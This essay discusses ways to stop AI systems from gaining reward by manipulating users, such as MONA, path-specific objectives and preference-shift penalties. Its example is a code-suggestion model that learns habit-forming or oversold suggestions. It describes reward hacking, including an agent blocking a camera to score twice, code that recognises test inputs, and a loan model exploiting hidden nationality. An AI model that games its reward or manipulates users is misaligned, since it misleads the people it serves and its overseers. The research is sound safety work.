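A score based on an action's results rewards every way the action influenced them, including ways nobody would approve of. Shortening the horizon doesn't help, because the present reward then includes the later ones. A forecast made without seeing the results can reward only effects that the overseer expects and thinks are good.

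In the three-suggestion example, if approval were set by playing out the rest of the session, the helper function would get 0.12 and the habit-forming suggestion 0.20, so the habit-forming one would win again. A reviewer who reads the code can see why the helper function is worth 0.12, but would find nothing in the habit-forming suggestion that helps the work.

What the overseer forecasts also matters. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy for the original reward if approval equals the true value of all later rewards under that policy. If the original reward is acceptance, the best policy may include influencing users. An overseer who had to predict future acceptances and knew the users well would approve the habit-forming suggestion. Overseers should therefore judge whether a suggestion helps the work.

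For the same reason, a better forecaster isn't always safer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market on the loan model's rewards. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it.

This conflicts with the hindsight ratings that reduced misleading sales talk in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, because those ratings depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts, combined with other methods against tricks that work within a single step. For code suggestions, a reasonable compromise might be to run tests the model didn't write, which can reveal flaws without taking the user's later behavior into account.

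### Reviewers for code suggestions

To apply MONA to a suggestion model, a company could show experienced programmers the code so far and the proposed suggestion, and ask them to rate how much the suggestion would help with the rest of the task. They wouldn't see whether the user accepted it or what happened next. The company would add their rating to the reward for acceptance or use it in place of that reward. In the example, adding an accurate rating of 0.12 for the helper function would bring its score to 0.22, ahead of the quick fix at 0.15 and the habit-forming suggestion at 0.05.

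GitHub's language-model grader already does something similar, but GitHub calibrated it on recorded acceptances and dismissals. If the users in those records had stopped checking carefully, the grader could have learned to approve code that careless users accept.

At the scale of a commercial product, a trained model would have to do most of the reviewing. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned approval in the grid world with the camera:

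| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results Google DeepMind released with its code, so they confirm the published contrast but don't come from a new full-length training run. For the third row, Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

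The absence of cheating in that run is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to block the camera. The classifiers also needed examples labelled as cheating, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it should work even when nobody can recognise the cheating.

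Even with good reviewers, code that only looks right would still earn approval. In the test-writing experiment, for example, a model could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. That takes a single step, so MONA does not discourage it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, since a few lines of code are easier to judge than an afternoon of an agent's work.

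MONA also discourages good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct cheating before it did serious harm.

### Leaving out reward that comes through the user

A developer can also keep the long horizon and change which later rewards count. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from *delicate state*, their term for a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. Their example is a person's political beliefs. For a suggestion model, the delicate state would be the user state, or at least the user's care in checking.

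Their method scores an action by the total reward it would lead to if the delicate state developed as it would under some default action, while the rest of the world responded to the actual action as usual. In the diagram, this removes every arrow through which the action could affect the delicate state, so by their Proposition 1 the model has no incentive to control that state.

They illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in and takes the short path. The path-specific learner evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.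 Similarly, a suggestion model could adapt to a user who has become more accepting without having an incentive to cause that change.

The developer has to decide how the user would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues offer three options:

| Default | What it would mean for a suggestion model |
|---|---|
| A trusted policy | Simulate how the user would change with an older version of the model, or with no suggestions |
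| A rule for how the state usually changes | Let readiness to accept rise at a typical rate |
| A fixed state | Treat the user as unchanged since the session began |

The second option has an obvious problem. The typical rise in acceptance among Copilot users, for example, may already include influence from earlier suggestions.

To train on such an objective, a company would need to use its logs to fit a model of how users respond, with the code, the suggestion and the user state as separate inputs. It could then simulate sessions in which the code changes but the user state follows the default. The helper function would score 0.22 and the habit-forming suggestion 0.05, as with an ideal reviewer.

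The main difficulty is telling the two kinds of effect apart, because both look the same in an acceptance log. Suppose the response model wrongly attributes part of the habit-forming suggestion's 0.20 to better code. The suggestion then overtakes the quick fix once the misattributed part exceeds 0.10, and the helper function once it exceeds 0.17. The method can therefore tolerate a fairly large error in this case, but the margin would be smaller for influence that loses less reward at first.

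Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, no experiment can identify these path-specific effects without further assumptions. Developers also have to draw the causal diagram correctly, measure states of mind at least partly, and make a moral choice about what counts as delicate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) classes optimizing with a deliberately inaccurate causal model as hiding an incentive rather than removing it. A real user would still accept more suggestions after being influenced, and this has no effect on training only as long as the model of the user omits it.

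Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. When selecting among recommenders, they scored each one as if users' interests had followed the default. Compared with ordinary selection, interests drifted less, accuracy was about the same, and loyalty changed as much. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end.

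The drift didn't stop, because these simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method makes a system safe only if changes that nobody aims for are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove. It might not hold for programmers, who could become careless without anyone aiming for it, since any tool that is usually right gives people a reason to check less.

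Holding the user fixed also removes a useful deterrent. In the overselling example, session training discourages overselling because disappointed users accept fewer suggestions afterwards. If training treats the user as unchanged, that loss no longer counts, and an oversold suggestion earns 0.20 at any horizon, compared with 0.15 for an honest one. Over five suggestions, training would credit overselling with 1.00 and honesty with 0.75, although real users would soon be disappointed.

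A developer could restore the deterrent by leaving trust out of the delicate state, as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty. Losing users' trust would then lower the score, but gaining it would raise the score whether or not the suggestions deserved it. The developer would also have to measure trust separately from carelessness, which can't be done with acceptance logs.

### Penalising changes in the user

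Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, let influence count but add terms that make it less rewarding. They score the items a user chooses three times: by the user's current preferences, by the preferences the user started with, and by those the user would have developed with random recommendations. Training maximises

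r(current) + ν₁ r(initial) + ν₂ r(random)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the other two scores matter. A recommender that turns its users into different people does well on the first term and badly on the others.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on past interactions to infer them and to predict how they would change under a new recommender. The network needs an assumption about how people choose, given their preferences. The researchers checked its predictions on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Those preferences tended to move towards whatever the users expected the recommender to offer.

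With all three terms weighted equally, and with direct access to the simulated users during training, the recommenders scored as follows:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
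| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long horizon produced the most engagement, but the items users chose had no value according to their initial preferences. The short horizon reduced this problem but did not solve it. With the penalty, the long horizon got the highest sum, which is unsurprising because it was trained to maximise that sum. Still, the result shows that a long horizon need not produce more influence than a short one if the objective accounts for influence.

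The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a fall of about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. This left engagement lower than that of the short-horizon recommender without a penalty.

In practice, a company would have to rely on the learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on that model instead of the simulated users themselves, the penalty still worked, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 without it. But the learned model was less accurate when used to evaluate the two long-horizon recommenders in the table. It estimated a sum of 8.91 for the one without a penalty, when the true figure was 6.33, and 14.87 instead of 16.05 for the one with a penalty. It ranked the two correctly but overestimated the unpenalised one, which would matter to a company deciding whether a new version is safe enough to release.

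Training could score each of a suggestion model's sessions twice, first using the user's current readiness to accept suggestions and then using their readiness when they started using the tool. If the second score has weight ν, the helper function scores 0.22 + 0.22ν and the habit-forming suggestion scores 0.25 + 0.05ν, so the helper function scores higher when ν is above about 0.18. Overselling still lowers the total, because the first score includes the effect of the user's disappointment. With ν = 1, a five-suggestion session that opens with an oversold suggestion scores 1.20, compared with 1.50 when all five suggestions are plain.

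The company would need logs from each user's first sessions, and data from different suggestion policies to learn how users change. Existing users are a poor starting point because earlier versions have already influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest inferring these users' initial preferences from their later behaviour, but that requires another learned model, with errors of its own. If the assumption about how people choose is wrong, the model may misclassify a change in the kind of work as a change in the user.

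A penalty also discourages changes that users would welcome, such as learning an unfamiliar library. The initial-preference term would keep rewarding suggestions suited to a beginner even after the programmer had learned the library. Path-specific objectives avoid this because they give the model no reason to cause or prevent a change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that a system shouldn't try to keep preferences static.

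Random recommendations are a rough stand-in for having no recommender, and they make even less sense for code, because users would ignore random lines or turn the tool off. People who work without suggestions are a more natural comparison, but there is no record of which suggestions they would have accepted. A company could show them an occasional suggestion to find out, at the risk of slightly influencing them too.

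Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a cap instead of a penalty. The cap limits how much a person's preferences can change in total and how fast, measured against a baseline policy. They argue that the right baseline depends on the setting, so minimal intervention may suit some products, while an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. By that reasoning, the baseline for a programmer learning a new library could be a good colleague's help.

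They leave open the choice of baseline, the size of the cap, and how to measure change. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. A programmer might arrive with a habit of pressing Tab without reading the suggestion, learned while using another company's tool. A model that tried to keep its users as it found them would have an incentive to preserve that habit.
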